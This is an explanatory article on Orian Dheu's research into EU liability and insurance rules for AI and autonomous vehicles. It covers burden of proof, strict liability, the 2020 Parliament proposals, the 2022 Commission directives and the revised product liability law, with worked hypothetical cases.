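# Orian Dheu on EU liability and insurance for AI and autonomous vehicles

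## Orian Dheu's research and the liability rules it examines

Orian Dheu is a legal scholar who researches who has to pay when a machine that makes some of its own decisions hurts somebody. Dheu wrote a doctorate on this question at KU Leuven, a university in Belgium, with autonomous vehicles as the test case. In this literature, an autonomous vehicle is one whose system performs some or all of the driving, so the term includes cars that still need a driver. Dheu has also written about damage involving artificial intelligence more broadly, mostly with the legal scholar Jan De Bruyne.

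Most of this work concerns extra-contractual liability, the duty to compensate someone for damage outside a contract, which English-speaking lawyers usually call tort. A pedestrian hit by a car has no contract with its driver or manufacturer, so any compensation has to come from this body of law or from an insurance scheme attached to it. Many of the rules are old. Belgium's went largely unchanged from 1804 until a new book of its Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2025.

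### Career and publications

Dheu worked in aviation law before researching liability for AI and autonomous vehicles. *Orian Dheu, ESR15 (KU Leuven)*, a profile on the website of the research network ETN-SAS, lists a bachelor's degree from Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and a master's in air law and management from Aix-Marseille University. Dheu then spent almost three years at the French civil aviation administration in Paris, studying regulatory and legal issues in general aviation.

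The network was Safer Autonomous Systems, which the EU funded to train fifteen doctoral researchers. Its members included the universities of Leuven and York, and companies such as Airbus and Bosch. Its stated aims were mostly about engineering, such as how to test a system whose behaviour changes after its design is finished. Dheu studied the law that applies when such a system fails. In a 2019 project poster, *Civil liability challenges for the mobility field*, Dheu proposed to develop a framework for allocating liability, with possible applications on roads, at sea and in the air.

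Dheu's 2023 thesis, *Autonomous vehicles crashing the law?*, compares liability and insurance in Belgian, French, English and EU law. Peggy Valcke and Ilse Samoy supervised it. According to *Orian Dheu*, an entry in the public research register researchportal.be, Dheu joined Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) on 1 February 2019 and is still a member. In 2025, however, Dheu reported working mainly as a jurist in a public administration, with an affiliation to CiTiP as a research fellow.

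The publications begin with *Of AI and Men* (2019), in which Dheu, writing alone, examined what a "human-centred" approach to AI means and what role it gives to law and regulation. In *The Emperor's new clothes* (2020), Dheu and Charlotte Ducuing set out a roadmap for conceptualising what they call the "New Vehicle". In *Flying High for AI?* (2021), Emanuilov and Dheu reviewed the EU aviation safety agency's plan for AI and argued that trust in it will also depend on working out who is liable for accidents. In *Overtrusting robots* (2021), Aroyo, de Bruyne and nine others, including Dheu, drew up a research agenda on what happens when people expect more of a robot than it can do.

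In 2023, the year of the thesis, Dheu also co-wrote three texts on AI liability. Dheu and De Bruyne wrote an article on the "multi-faceted" reality of tort law, about how every choice of liability rule involves further choices. De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing evaluated two directives that the European Commission had proposed in 2022. De Bruyne and Dheu also published *Liability for damage caused by artificial intelligence – some food for thought and current proposals*.

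Most recently, Dheu, De Bruyne, Valcke and Samoy (2024) contributed a chapter on Belgium to an edited book. According to its one-sentence abstract, Belgium has no special liability regime for autonomous vehicles, so victims must rely on existing legal frameworks.

### Fault, strict liability and product liability

Those frameworks differ mainly in what the victim has to prove. Courts almost everywhere start from the principle that whoever asserts a fact has to prove it. This burden of proof determines who loses when a fact stays uncertain.

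Fault-based liability is the default. The victim must prove wrongful conduct, damage, and a causal link between them. Proof that a machine caused serious harm is not enough without proof that a person behaved wrongly. In Belgium, conduct is wrongful if it breaks a specific legal rule, or if a cautious and reasonable person in the same circumstances would have acted differently. Aroyo and colleagues give the example of a driver who stops watching the road, assuming that the car's autonomous system will react when necessary. If the car then crashes, the driver may be at fault for breaking a traffic rule or for carelessness.

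Strict liability applies even if the person held liable did nothing wrong. The victim must still prove the damage and its cause, and sue the person the rule designates, such as the operator of an aircraft.

Aviation law, Dheu's original field, is a good example. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, as Emanuilov and Dheu explain, an airline is strictly liable to its passengers up to a ceiling, originally 100,000 special drawing rights (a unit of account of the International Monetary Fund). Above the ceiling, there is only a rebuttable presumption of liability, which the airline can overcome by proving that it was not negligent. No comparable common rule covers people on the ground. A 1952 convention would make aircraft operators strictly liable to them, but few countries have ratified it. Some European countries apply strict liability and others require fault, and only some cap the amount.

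Strict liability can also come with conditions that bring back much of the difficulty. Belgian law makes the custodian of a thing, meaning whoever directs and controls it, strictly liable for the damage it does, but only if the victim proves that the thing was defective.

The same condition is central to product liability, which the EU harmonised through the Product Liability Directive of 1985. Under the directive, a producer must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

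A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people may legitimately expect in all the circumstances, including how the producer presented it, the use one could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. The relevant expectations are those of the public, or of the product's intended audience, rather than those of the particular victim. Aroyo and colleagues note that a manufacturer who emphasises the safety of an autonomous system may face a higher risk of liability, because this raises the public's legitimate expectations. An old model does not become defective merely because a better one comes out.

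The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, but not damage to the defective product itself. A claim expires ten years after the producer put the product into circulation. The producer has several defences, including that the defect probably did not exist at that time, or that scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover it (the development-risk defence).

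A robot is plainly a product, and one can treat the program that steers it as a component. It is much less clear whether a program sold on its own is a product under the 1985 directive, and Belgium's implementing law covers only tangible goods. The Revised Product Liability Directive includes software, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

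### National law, European law and insurance

SCL's *Liability for AI*, an account of a 2019 report by experts the Commission had appointed, notes that the EU regulates product liability, while member states regulate nearly all other liability, with exceptions in specific sectors or under special legislation. The experts concluded that the existing regimes give victims of new technologies at least basic protection, but warned that some victims might find it harder to obtain compensation that seems justified.

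Even where the liability rule is European, national courts apply national law to decide how convincing the evidence must be and, in large part, what counts as a causal link. So two people with the same injury from the same model of robot could get different results in Brussels and Paris.

A liability insurer normally pays only what its policyholder owes. Insurance helps ensure that the defendant can pay, which is why legislators often pair strict liability with a duty to insure. The 1985 directive, however, makes producers liable without requiring them to carry insurance.

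For road traffic, by contrast, EU law requires vehicles to have liability insurance so that accident victims can be compensated, but lets each country decide who is liable. Some countries have partly separated compensation from liability. Lexgo's *Autonomous vehicles in Belgium* explains that pedestrians and cyclists there can claim from the motor insurer when a vehicle is involved in an accident, without having to show that the driver did anything wrong. The insurer pays only for injury, death and damage to clothing.

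In *Attributing Liability for Autonomous Vehicles*, Dao describes EU law in this area as "insurance-first", combined with modernised product liability for harm involving software. This makes matters much simpler for the victim. An insurer that has paid and wants to recover the money from the carmaker still has to prove that the car was defective, but it can afford to hire an engineer to help.

### Why AI makes proof harder

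Other industries also produce complicated evidence, and Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, mentions energy and pharmaceuticals as complex industries before asking what is particular about AI. Part of the answer is opacity, since the people who receive a system's output rarely have a concrete sense of how the inputs produced it. Another part is a specific kind of complexity, in which many actors and components combine in non-linear ways to produce the system's behaviour. A victim may therefore know exactly what a machine did but not why, and fault, defect and causation all depend in some way on the reason.

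The abstract of *Autonomous vehicles crashing the law?* lists autonomous decision-making, the potential for self-learning, and reliance on data and connectivity as further features that will strain the present rules. These features cause problems at different points in a claim.

Autonomy removes the human whose conduct a court would normally examine. Emanuilov and Dheu argue that it blurs intent and causation in fault-based liability. In the 2019 poster, Dheu had asked whether the manufacturer becomes more exposed to liability if the human operator's role fades.

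Foreseeability is disputed here. Under Belgian law, for example, a defendant breaches the general duty of care only if they could reasonably have foreseen that their conduct might cause some damage. The developer of an unpredictable system can argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage. The opposing argument is that anyone who releases a system knowing that it may develop harmful behaviour has foreseen enough, since the law does not require them to foresee the exact accident. This second argument seems better where the type of harm is obvious, as with a heavy machine moving among people, but it is weaker where the harm is unusual. In either case a judge has to decide, and the victim cannot know the decision in advance.

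Connectivity increases the number of parties who may be responsible for a crash, since the cause may be the vehicle's own code, a recent software update, a lost network signal or a cyberattack. This can make a claim harder for the victim, who has to show which contribution mattered while each party blames the others. It is also uncertain how far the 1985 directive treats weak cybersecurity as a defect.

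A program that learns from data can run exactly as written and still give a bad answer if its training examples were poor or unlike the case at hand. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour for this reason, there may be no visible malfunction from which to infer a defect.

A self-learning system may have changed between leaving the factory and causing an accident. This favours the producer under the 1985 directive, which provides a defence if the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. It is also debatable whether an unexpected decision by a system designed to adapt is a defect.

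### An example: the surgical robot

In a hypothetical case, a robot operating under a surgeon's supervision cuts an artery and injures the patient. The example excludes any claim under the patient's contract with the hospital.

To win a fault-based claim, the patient has to show that a particular person behaved wrongly. But the surgeon followed the training and had half a second to intervene, and the developer tested the system and can document the tests. The robot's records may contain evidence of a careless design decision, but the hospital and the manufacturer hold those records, and the patient has to pay an expert to interpret them.

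A strict liability rule would avoid that search, if one applied. No EU regime imposes strict liability specifically on those who operate surgical robots, and the experts' 2019 proposals might not have changed this. According to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an explanation of the experts' report by the trade association Eurosmart, the experts wanted strict liability and mandatory insurance for fully autonomous systems that expose the public to serious risk, such as drones. Surgical devices would count as low-risk because they endanger "only" the patient. In Belgium, the patient could try to hold the hospital liable as custodian of the robot, but would have to prove that the robot was defective.

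Product liability claims face the same obstacle. A cut artery does not prove that the robot was defective, since human surgeons cut arteries too. It is also unclear whether the public may expect the robot to be as safe as an average surgeon or as the best competing machine. The patient has a stronger case if other robots of the same model have failed. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a series of pacemakers has a potential defect, a court may treat each device in the series as defective without proof that the patient's own device had the fault. The same reasoning seems to suit identical copies of software, but a robot that has kept learning in its own hospital is no longer an identical copy, so the first patient it injures has no series of identical robots to cite. The hospital's liability insurer does not have to pay until the patient establishes that the hospital or another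 person covered by its policy is liable.

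## The choices behind AI liability and insurance rules

The patient injured by the surgical robot would benefit from a rule that makes proof easier, by reversing the burden of proof, or unnecessary, by making the operator strictly liable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law* (2023), an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, Dheu and De Bruyne argue that every such choice leads to others. They warn in the abstract that proposals may be too simple to implement if they overlook these further choices, and they use the burden of proof and strict liability as examples. Official proposals from 2019 and 2020 show some of the further choices.

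### Easing the burden of proof

A legislator who wants to ease the burden of proof has to decide which facts victims should no longer have to prove. Fault, defect and causation are separate, and help with one may be useless without help with another. If a court presumes that a hospital was careless, the patient can still lose if nobody can show that the carelessness caused the injury.

In its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended that victims should generally still have to prove what caused their harm. Once a victim had proved that the technology caused it, the defendant would have to disprove a defect or fault, but only if proving one would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim. The experts also listed six factors that might justify easing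 the burden of proving causation, such as how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm and how far anyone can reconstruct what happened inside it. This is sensible, but a judge would weigh these factors only after the victim had sued, so the victim would have to start an expensive case without knowing who bears the burden of proof.

The legislator must also choose how to help victims with the burden of proof. Reversing the burden requires the defendant to disprove an element of the claim, such as fault, from the outset. A rebuttable presumption often requires the victim to prove some other fact first. A disclosure rule leaves the burden on the victim and gives them access to evidence. Disclosure is the mildest option for defendants, but it does not help the victim if the robot kept no records.

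The experts combined these methods, as the Commission later did in its 2022 proposals. Producers would have to build in logging where appropriate and proportionate. If the logs were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume the facts the victim needed them to prove. Breaking a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred would also reverse the burden of proof.

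Legislators also have to decide which systems the rule covers. The experts would have made much of the relief depend on how hard the proof is in each case. A legislator could instead limit it to a fixed category of systems. This is more predictable, but it helps people harmed by a simple system in the category while excluding those harmed by an opaque system outside it.

Finally, the defendant may know as little as the victim. A hospital usually cannot inspect the code of a robot it has bought, and if the manufacturer never built in a recorder, the hospital has to pay for that omission under a presumption based on missing logs. The experts therefore proposed letting the operator recover its money from the producer. They also proposed that suppliers who jointly provide parts of one system would be liable together if the victim can show that one of the parts caused the damage in a way that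 triggers liability, but not which part.

### Designing strict liability

Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove fault, but *Liability in the Age of AI* (2022) notes that they still have to show that the defendant's risk materialised. For example, a cyclist who falls while a delivery robot is passing has to prove that the robot contributed to the fall.

It is also unclear who should be liable. The Expert Group chose the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology. But a system may have two operators. A frontend operator, such as a delivery company, decides to use the system, while a backend operator continuously defines its features and provides essential support. The experts would have held liable whichever had more control. This seems fair between the companies, but an injured cyclist cannot easily find out which company had more control.

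In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) recommends making a single operator responsible for a high-risk system. This makes it easier for the victim to know whom to sue, but compensation then depends on that operator being able to pay. Joint liability gives the victim a second source of money, but it means two companies insure much the same risk.

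The legislator then has to describe the risks. Courts could apply a general description, such as the experts' reference to significant harm in non-private environments, to machines that nobody has invented yet, but a company might not know in advance whether it was covered. A list of specific risks would make that clearer to companies but could miss later inventions. The legislator must also decide whether to cover only physical damage or also losses such as those from a wrongly refused loan, which defences to allow, and whether to limit the amount of compensation. A limit makes the liability easier to insure but leaves some victims without full compensation.

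### The European Parliament's draft and its critics

In May 2020 the legal affairs committee published Axel Voss's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (2020), which answered most of these questions. Voss saw one important gap in the existing law, which was claims against the deployer, the person who decides on an AI system's use, controls its risk, and benefits from it. He compared the deployer to the owner of a car or a pet. The draft asked the Commission to propose a regulation and included its full text.

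Deployers of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for death, injury and damage to property. An annex listed five kinds of system: drones, vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. The Commission would review the list every six months. Deployers could escape liability only by proving *force majeure* (an extraordinary event outside their control) or that the victim was mainly responsible. Showing that they had been careful, or that the system had acted autonomously, would not be enough. They would have to carry liability insurance. For any one operation of a system, they would pay at most €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for damage to property.

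For all other systems, liability would still depend on fault, but the court would presume that the deployer was at fault. The surgical robot probably belongs here, since the draft's preamble contrasts hospital surgery with high-risk uses. The hospital could rebut the presumption by proving that it had chosen a suitable robot, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all the updates. The preamble would make this easier. Under it, courts should presume, for instance, that a deployer took care in selecting a system if the system was certified, and in maintaining it if the deployer had installed every available update. A well-organised hospital could therefore defeat the claim even if no one found out why the robot cut the artery.

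De Bruyne and Dheu welcomed the initiative but made four criticisms of the draft in their blog post *An EU Perspective on Liability and Artificial Intelligence*.

They objected that the draft applied one framework to every sector and did not seem to take existing sectoral regimes into account. They thought differences between sectors could justify more specific rules. The draft did allow existing compulsory insurance to count if it covered the required amounts, but the regulation would prevail over conflicting national rules on strict liability for an AI system.

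De Bruyne and Dheu also argued that the draft undermined its own aim of harmonisation, because it left several matters, and the interpretation of terms such as "due diligence", to national law. The problem is clearest for systems outside the high-risk list, where national law would decide how much compensation victims receive and how long they have to sue. The objection is weaker for undefined terms, because the Court of Justice normally gives such terms in an EU regulation a common European meaning, though this can take many years of cases.

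Their third criticism was that the draft treated the Product Liability Directive as more or less adequate for AI, when the directive needed several amendments. This would have affected deployers as well as victims. A deployer that had compensated a victim could try to recover the money from the producer, but it would be doing so under the same directive and would face the same doubts about whether software is a product and what counts as a defect.

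De Bruyne and Dheu also thought the caps might be too low for accidents with severe damage or many parties. They noted that the annex omitted healthcare, although the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI had named it as a sector where significant risks can occur. They found the definition of a deployer very broad and unclear. If a family lends its driverless car to a neighbour, for example, the family and the neighbour each decide on its use in some sense, and both benefit.

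On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a revised version, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It replaced the deployer with frontend and backend operators, who would be jointly liable and would both need insurance. A backend operator who was also the producer, however, would generally fall under product liability. Producers would have to provide information to victims as well as to operators. Parliament now also urged the Commission to revise the Product Liability Directive and clarify whether it covers digital content. The new text also covered significant immaterial harm if it led to a verifiable economic loss.

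On two points De Bruyne and Dheu had raised, the result was arguably worse for victims. Parliament left the annex blank, so healthcare was still not listed, and the preamble still contrasted surgery with high-risk uses. Parliament also lowered the caps to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and immaterial harm.

The new caps are hard to compare with the old ones. The draft capped the total compensation for everyone hurt in the same operation of an AI system. The resolution refers to harm to "an affected person", which suggests a separate cap for each victim. But Parliament kept the next paragraph, which reduces everyone's compensation proportionally if the combined claims exceed the "maximum total amounts", even though the preceding paragraph no longer sets any total.

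### An accident above the cap

Suppose a delivery company's drone falls on a street market and starts a fire. Four people are injured, with losses of €8 million, €4 million, €2 million and €2 million. The fire does €3 million of damage to a building and destroys goods belonging to ten stallholders, who lose €100,000 each. The losses total €20 million, counting only the kinds of damage that both texts cover.

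Under the draft, the €16 million in injury claims exceeds the €10 million cap, so each injured person receives 62.5% of their loss. The €4 million in property claims exceeds the €2 million cap, so the owners receive half of theirs. The resolution gives two further results, depending on how a court reads it.

| Amounts in € million | Loss | Draft | Resolution, cap for each person | Resolution, cap on the total |
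|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person needing lifelong care | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Second injured person | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Third injured person | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Fourth injured person | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Owner of the building | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ten stallholders together | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 3 |

Under a cap for each person, the insurer pays smaller claims in full, and the person with the worst injury bears most of the shortfall. This kind of cap also exposes the insurer to a much larger maximum loss. If the drone had injured a hundred people, each with losses of at least €2 million, the insurer would owe €200 million for injuries alone, compared with €10 million under the draft.

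The victims could sue the drone's producer for the rest of their losses if they could prove a defect. The draft has no clear rule on whether they could also sue the delivery company for the remainder under national fault-based law. Its preamble encourages member states to set up temporary compensation funds in exceptional cases where losses greatly exceed the caps, but the victims would have no right to one. The draft also doesn't define a single "operation", so if one faulty update brought down twenty drones on the same afternoon, lawyers could dispute whether that was one operation or several.

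### Insurance as a way of governing AI risk

Holding the delivery company liable for €12 million does little for victims if it has €100,000 in the bank. The Expert Group considered compulsory insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the potential harm, and the less likely operators are to be able to pay for it themselves. It added that compensation funds could protect victims who are entitled to money but cannot collect it.

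In their blog post, De Bruyne and Dheu report that the draft includes a duty to insure and that the Commission was also considering mandatory insurance alongside strict liability. They do not assess how well mandatory insurance would work.

A duty to insure also needs supporting rules. The Parliament's texts give victims no direct claim against the insurer and set up no permanent fund for victims of uninsured operators. EU motor insurance law provides for both.

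Insurance may also prevent accidents. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes the main tools: insurers can require customers to meet a safety standard, charge careful customers less, audit them, and refuse claims when a customer breaks the policy's terms. Refusing claims could defeat the purpose of compulsory insurance, since the victim goes unpaid because of the operator's breach. A legislator can avoid this by making the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from its customer.

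Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm where companies had too little reason to be careful in the first place, but accepts the usual objection that insured people may take more risks because someone else will pay (moral hazard). AI developers are under pressure to release products quickly, and might go bankrupt before paying for a very large disaster. One of Trout's historical examples is American workers' compensation. After the law clearly made employers liable in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the insurers, because machinery and working practices were also improving.

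Trout is replying to the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages safety. Trout concedes that an insurer sometimes saves more by hiring lawyers than by preventing accidents. After some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. Trout thinks strict liability (liability without fault) for certain catastrophic harms would help, since insurers would have less reason to fight over negligence and more reason to prevent the damage. If so, the choice between fault and strict liability affects what insurers do as well as what victims have to prove.

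To reward caution, however, an insurer must distinguish careful customers from careless ones, usually by looking at past claims. Voss acknowledged that such data were missing for AI but trusted the market to develop suitable products. By October, Parliament was less confident, warning that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably produce uniform policies at disproportionately high premiums, and would encourage operators to buy the cheapest cover instead of the best. It wanted the Commission to work with insurers on data and new models, and suggested investigating whether to attach insurance to the product instead of the responsible person.

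Trout considers the lack of past claims a distraction, because every new risk begins without them and insurers can test AI systems cheaply by trying to make them fail. Insurers of American nuclear plants also had very little data in the 1970s. They estimated one serious incident in 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Trout is more concerned that AI changes quickly, so last year's losses may be of little use in predicting next year's. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem and now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire.

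According to the abstract of *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), recent EU legislation can help insurers assess AI risks, but it can also make those risks harder to foresee by adding legal and causal uncertainties. An insurer that does not know whether a court will presume a defect, or whether a cap applies to each victim, has to charge for that uncertainty as well as the risk itself.

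AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to explore excluding liabilities tied to businesses' use of AI, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's policy blog. When the post appeared, regulators had made no final decision and no exclusion was in force. The post, which was not written on behalf of the OECD, recommends that insurers instead make full cover conditional on good risk management, as cyber insurers do. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face.

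Some of the optimism about insurance comes from people who may profit from it. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in this market, and discloses this, adding that the research predates the job and was not funded by the company. In another article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and Dattani argue that insurance can reward secure AI as fire insurance once rewarded safer buildings. Dattani co-founded AIUC, and Trout was a consultant to it. The company develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers, so it would gain if insurers made cover conditional on them. This does not make the argument wrong, but the historical evidence deserves more weight than the predictions about AI.

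Exclusions would be a particular problem under a law like the one Parliament requested. Operators of high-risk systems would have to be insured, but no insurer would have to sell them a policy, so if insurers withdrew, the duty to insure would in effect become a ban on operating those systems. Trout's preferred remedy is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that AI companies would own together. If that failed, the government could require companies to carry catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to offer it through a joint pool. These ideas are mainly about the developers of the most advanced models, so a delivery company with ten drones would still need an ordinary insurer to sell it a policy.

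## The Commission's two proposals of 2022 and what became of them

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability directives. The AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove. The Revised Product Liability Directive would replace the 1985 rules and cover all kinds of products, including software. Neither included the strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems that the European Parliament had requested in 2020. The EU adopted the Revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive a year later.

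*The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing, 2023) evaluated both texts while they were still proposals. According to the abstract, they welcomed both but wanted the EU to resolve several problems: unclear terms, the position of claimants, the uncertain interaction with other EU initiatives, and many questions of interpretation in the fault-based rules. Their more fundamental objection was that the product liability proposal tried to capture every liability issue with AI systems, and so lost its connection to the concept of a product.

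### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The Commission feared that the opacity of AI would make claims so slow and expensive that victims would give up. It also expected national governments to adopt diverging rules. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a version that the Commission updated for national delegations, notes that the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned clarifying liability. It also cites an estimate that targeted EU rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7%.

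Victims would still have sued under national law, and the directive would have helped them obtain evidence and prove causation without creating a new kind of liability.

The rules on evidence applied only to high-risk systems, as defined by the AI Act, the EU's general law on the safety of AI. A court could order the provider of such a system, or a business using it, to disclose relevant evidence if the system was suspected of causing damage. People who had not yet sued first had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused. They also needed enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to consider the company's trade secrets.

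If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption.

In a typical AI case, someone's fault affects the system's output, and the output then causes the damage. The directive would have let courts presume only the link between the fault and the output. De Bruyne and Ooms (2025), in *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, list three conditions for this presumption. The claimant would have to establish the fault, either by proving it or through the presumption that follows a refusal to disclose. It would have to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. And the claimant would have to prove that the output caused the damage.

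The presumption also had exceptions. For a high-risk system, the court did not have to presume the connection if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove it. This would have rewarded companies for keeping good records and handing them over, though the claimant might still have had to pay an expert to interpret them. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court thought the connection was excessively difficult to prove. For people using AI privately, the presumption applied only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were able and required to do so.

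The Commission described this as a first, "minimally invasive" stage. It planned to review later whether the EU needed stronger measures, including strict liability and compulsory insurance.

### A claim by a rejected job applicant

Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives discrimination by AI during recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have simplified. The AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, so an applicant could have used the directive's disclosure rules.

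Suppose an employer uses a program to score applicants for an accounting job. A woman with ten years' experience and a two-year career break is automatically rejected. She suspects that the program learned from past hiring decisions to mark down career breaks, which are more common among women, and she wants to sue the company that made it.

She asks the developer for its records on the training data, and it refuses. To get a court order, she needs something that makes her claim plausible, and a rejection email is probably not enough. Knowing that a less experienced man got an interview would help, but applicants rarely know who else applied.

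If she gets the order and the developer ignores it, the court presumes that the developer broke the relevant rules on training data. If the developer complies, she has to find the breach in the documents, probably with a paid expert. She then has to persuade the court that the poor data is reasonably likely to have lowered her score before the court presumes that it did.

She still has to prove that the score caused her harm. If 150 people applied for one job, she might have been rejected anyway. National law would determine whether she could recover money for a lost chance or for the humiliation of discrimination.

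The directive might also not have covered her claim at all, because its preamble excluded damage caused by a human decision where the AI system had only provided information or advice. If a recruiter had looked at the scores before rejecting her, the developer could have argued that this exclusion applied. Many defendants could have made the same argument, because the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

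A claim against the employer would be easier, with or without the directive. Under existing EU equality law, once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

### National concepts of fault

The directive left the definition of fault largely to national law, but it also described fault as a failure to comply with a "duty of care". De Bruyne and Ooms, who draw on the 2023 article here, explain why this description fits Belgian law badly. Belgian lawyers generally agree that someone can be at fault without breaching any pre-existing duty. Belgian courts judge conduct by the standard of a reasonable person, whereas the directive seemed to treat care as a separate obligation.

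It was also unclear whether fault needed a subjective element. Besides wrongful conduct, Belgian law traditionally required that the person had acted of their own free will and could control their conduct and assess its consequences, so someone in a severe psychotic episode might act wrongfully without being at fault. The directive did not mention this element, and its clause allowing national rules more favourable to claimants did not settle whether national courts could still require it. The problem would probably have mattered more for private individuals than for companies. In Belgium it may have faded anyway, since the Civil Code's new definition of fault no longer mentions a subjective element.

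The doubt about foreseeability seems to matter more in practice. De Bruyne and Ooms note that the directive did not make clear whether its duty of care included the Belgian requirement of foreseeable damage. If it did not, and national courts could add that requirement, the developer of the recruitment program could admit that its training data broke the AI Act and still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

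Li and Schütte argue in *The Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* that such differences in national law might have kept the directive from reaching its full potential. The Commission could have avoided this only by defining fault for the whole EU, which would have meant rewriting a central part of every country's tort law.

### The Revised Product Liability Directive

The EU already had common rules on product liability, so the Commission could amend those instead of building on 27 sets of national rules. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, calls the result a complete overhaul of the 1985 directive.

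The new directive treats software as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk, inside a machine or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform its functions, such as the traffic data in a navigation system.

This broad scope bears on De Bruyne and colleagues' objection that the concept of a product was losing its meaning. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* identifies three routes by which a digital offering can come under the directive. The offering may itself be software on the market, its supplier may use software to provide it as a service, or it may be a service related to other software. The objection has some force, since lawyers need three routes to classify an online chatbot. But there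 is a good practical reason for the broad scope, because a company could otherwise avoid liability by running a program on its own servers instead of having customers install it. The boundary is still awkward because, under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may therefore be covered because it is software, while an e-book with the same advice is not.

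Under the directive, a manufacturer can also no longer argue that a defect did not exist when the product went into circulation if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so manufacturers often keep it for years. The preamble applies the same principle to machine-learning algorithms, and courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

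The development-risk defence remains, but the manufacturer must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the product was under its control. Countries may, under certain conditions, exclude this defence for particular kinds of product.

If the injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* notes that failing to comply with the AI Act can trigger this presumption. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes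 that the defect caused the damage.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases, and it is more favourable to victims in the 2024 law than in the proposal that De Bruyne and colleagues assessed. The EU also changed several other points during the negotiations.

| Point | Proposal of 2022 | Law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety a product must provide | What the public at large may expect | What a person may expect, or what EU or national law requires |
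| Who can obtain disclosure | The injured person | The injured person and, in some cases, the defendant |
| What a victim must show in a complex case | That the product contributed to the damage, and that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely | That a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely |
| Final time limit for injuries that appear slowly | 15 years | 25 years |

The patient injured by the surgical robot would do better under these rules if the robot reached the market after 9 December 2026. The patient could ask the court for the robot's records after showing, for example, that it moved without a command from the surgeon. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume a defect. If the manufacturer disclosed the records but no expert could explain the movement, the patient could rely on the presumption for complex cases. Under the preamble, claimants do not have to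 explain how an AI system's characteristics make their case difficult. If the manufacturer still controlled the robot's learning software, it could not defend itself by arguing that the robot had learned the movement in the hospital.

The patient would still have to show that a defect was likely, and national courts will decide how likely is enough. The 2023 article had already warned that national courts may differ in how they interpret vague words in the proposal, such as "substantial", "relevant" and "proportionate", and De Bruyne and Ooms repeat the warning. De Boiscuille, in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, similarly concludes that the reform as a whole brings AI within product liability but only partly adapts the rules to the difficulty of proof.

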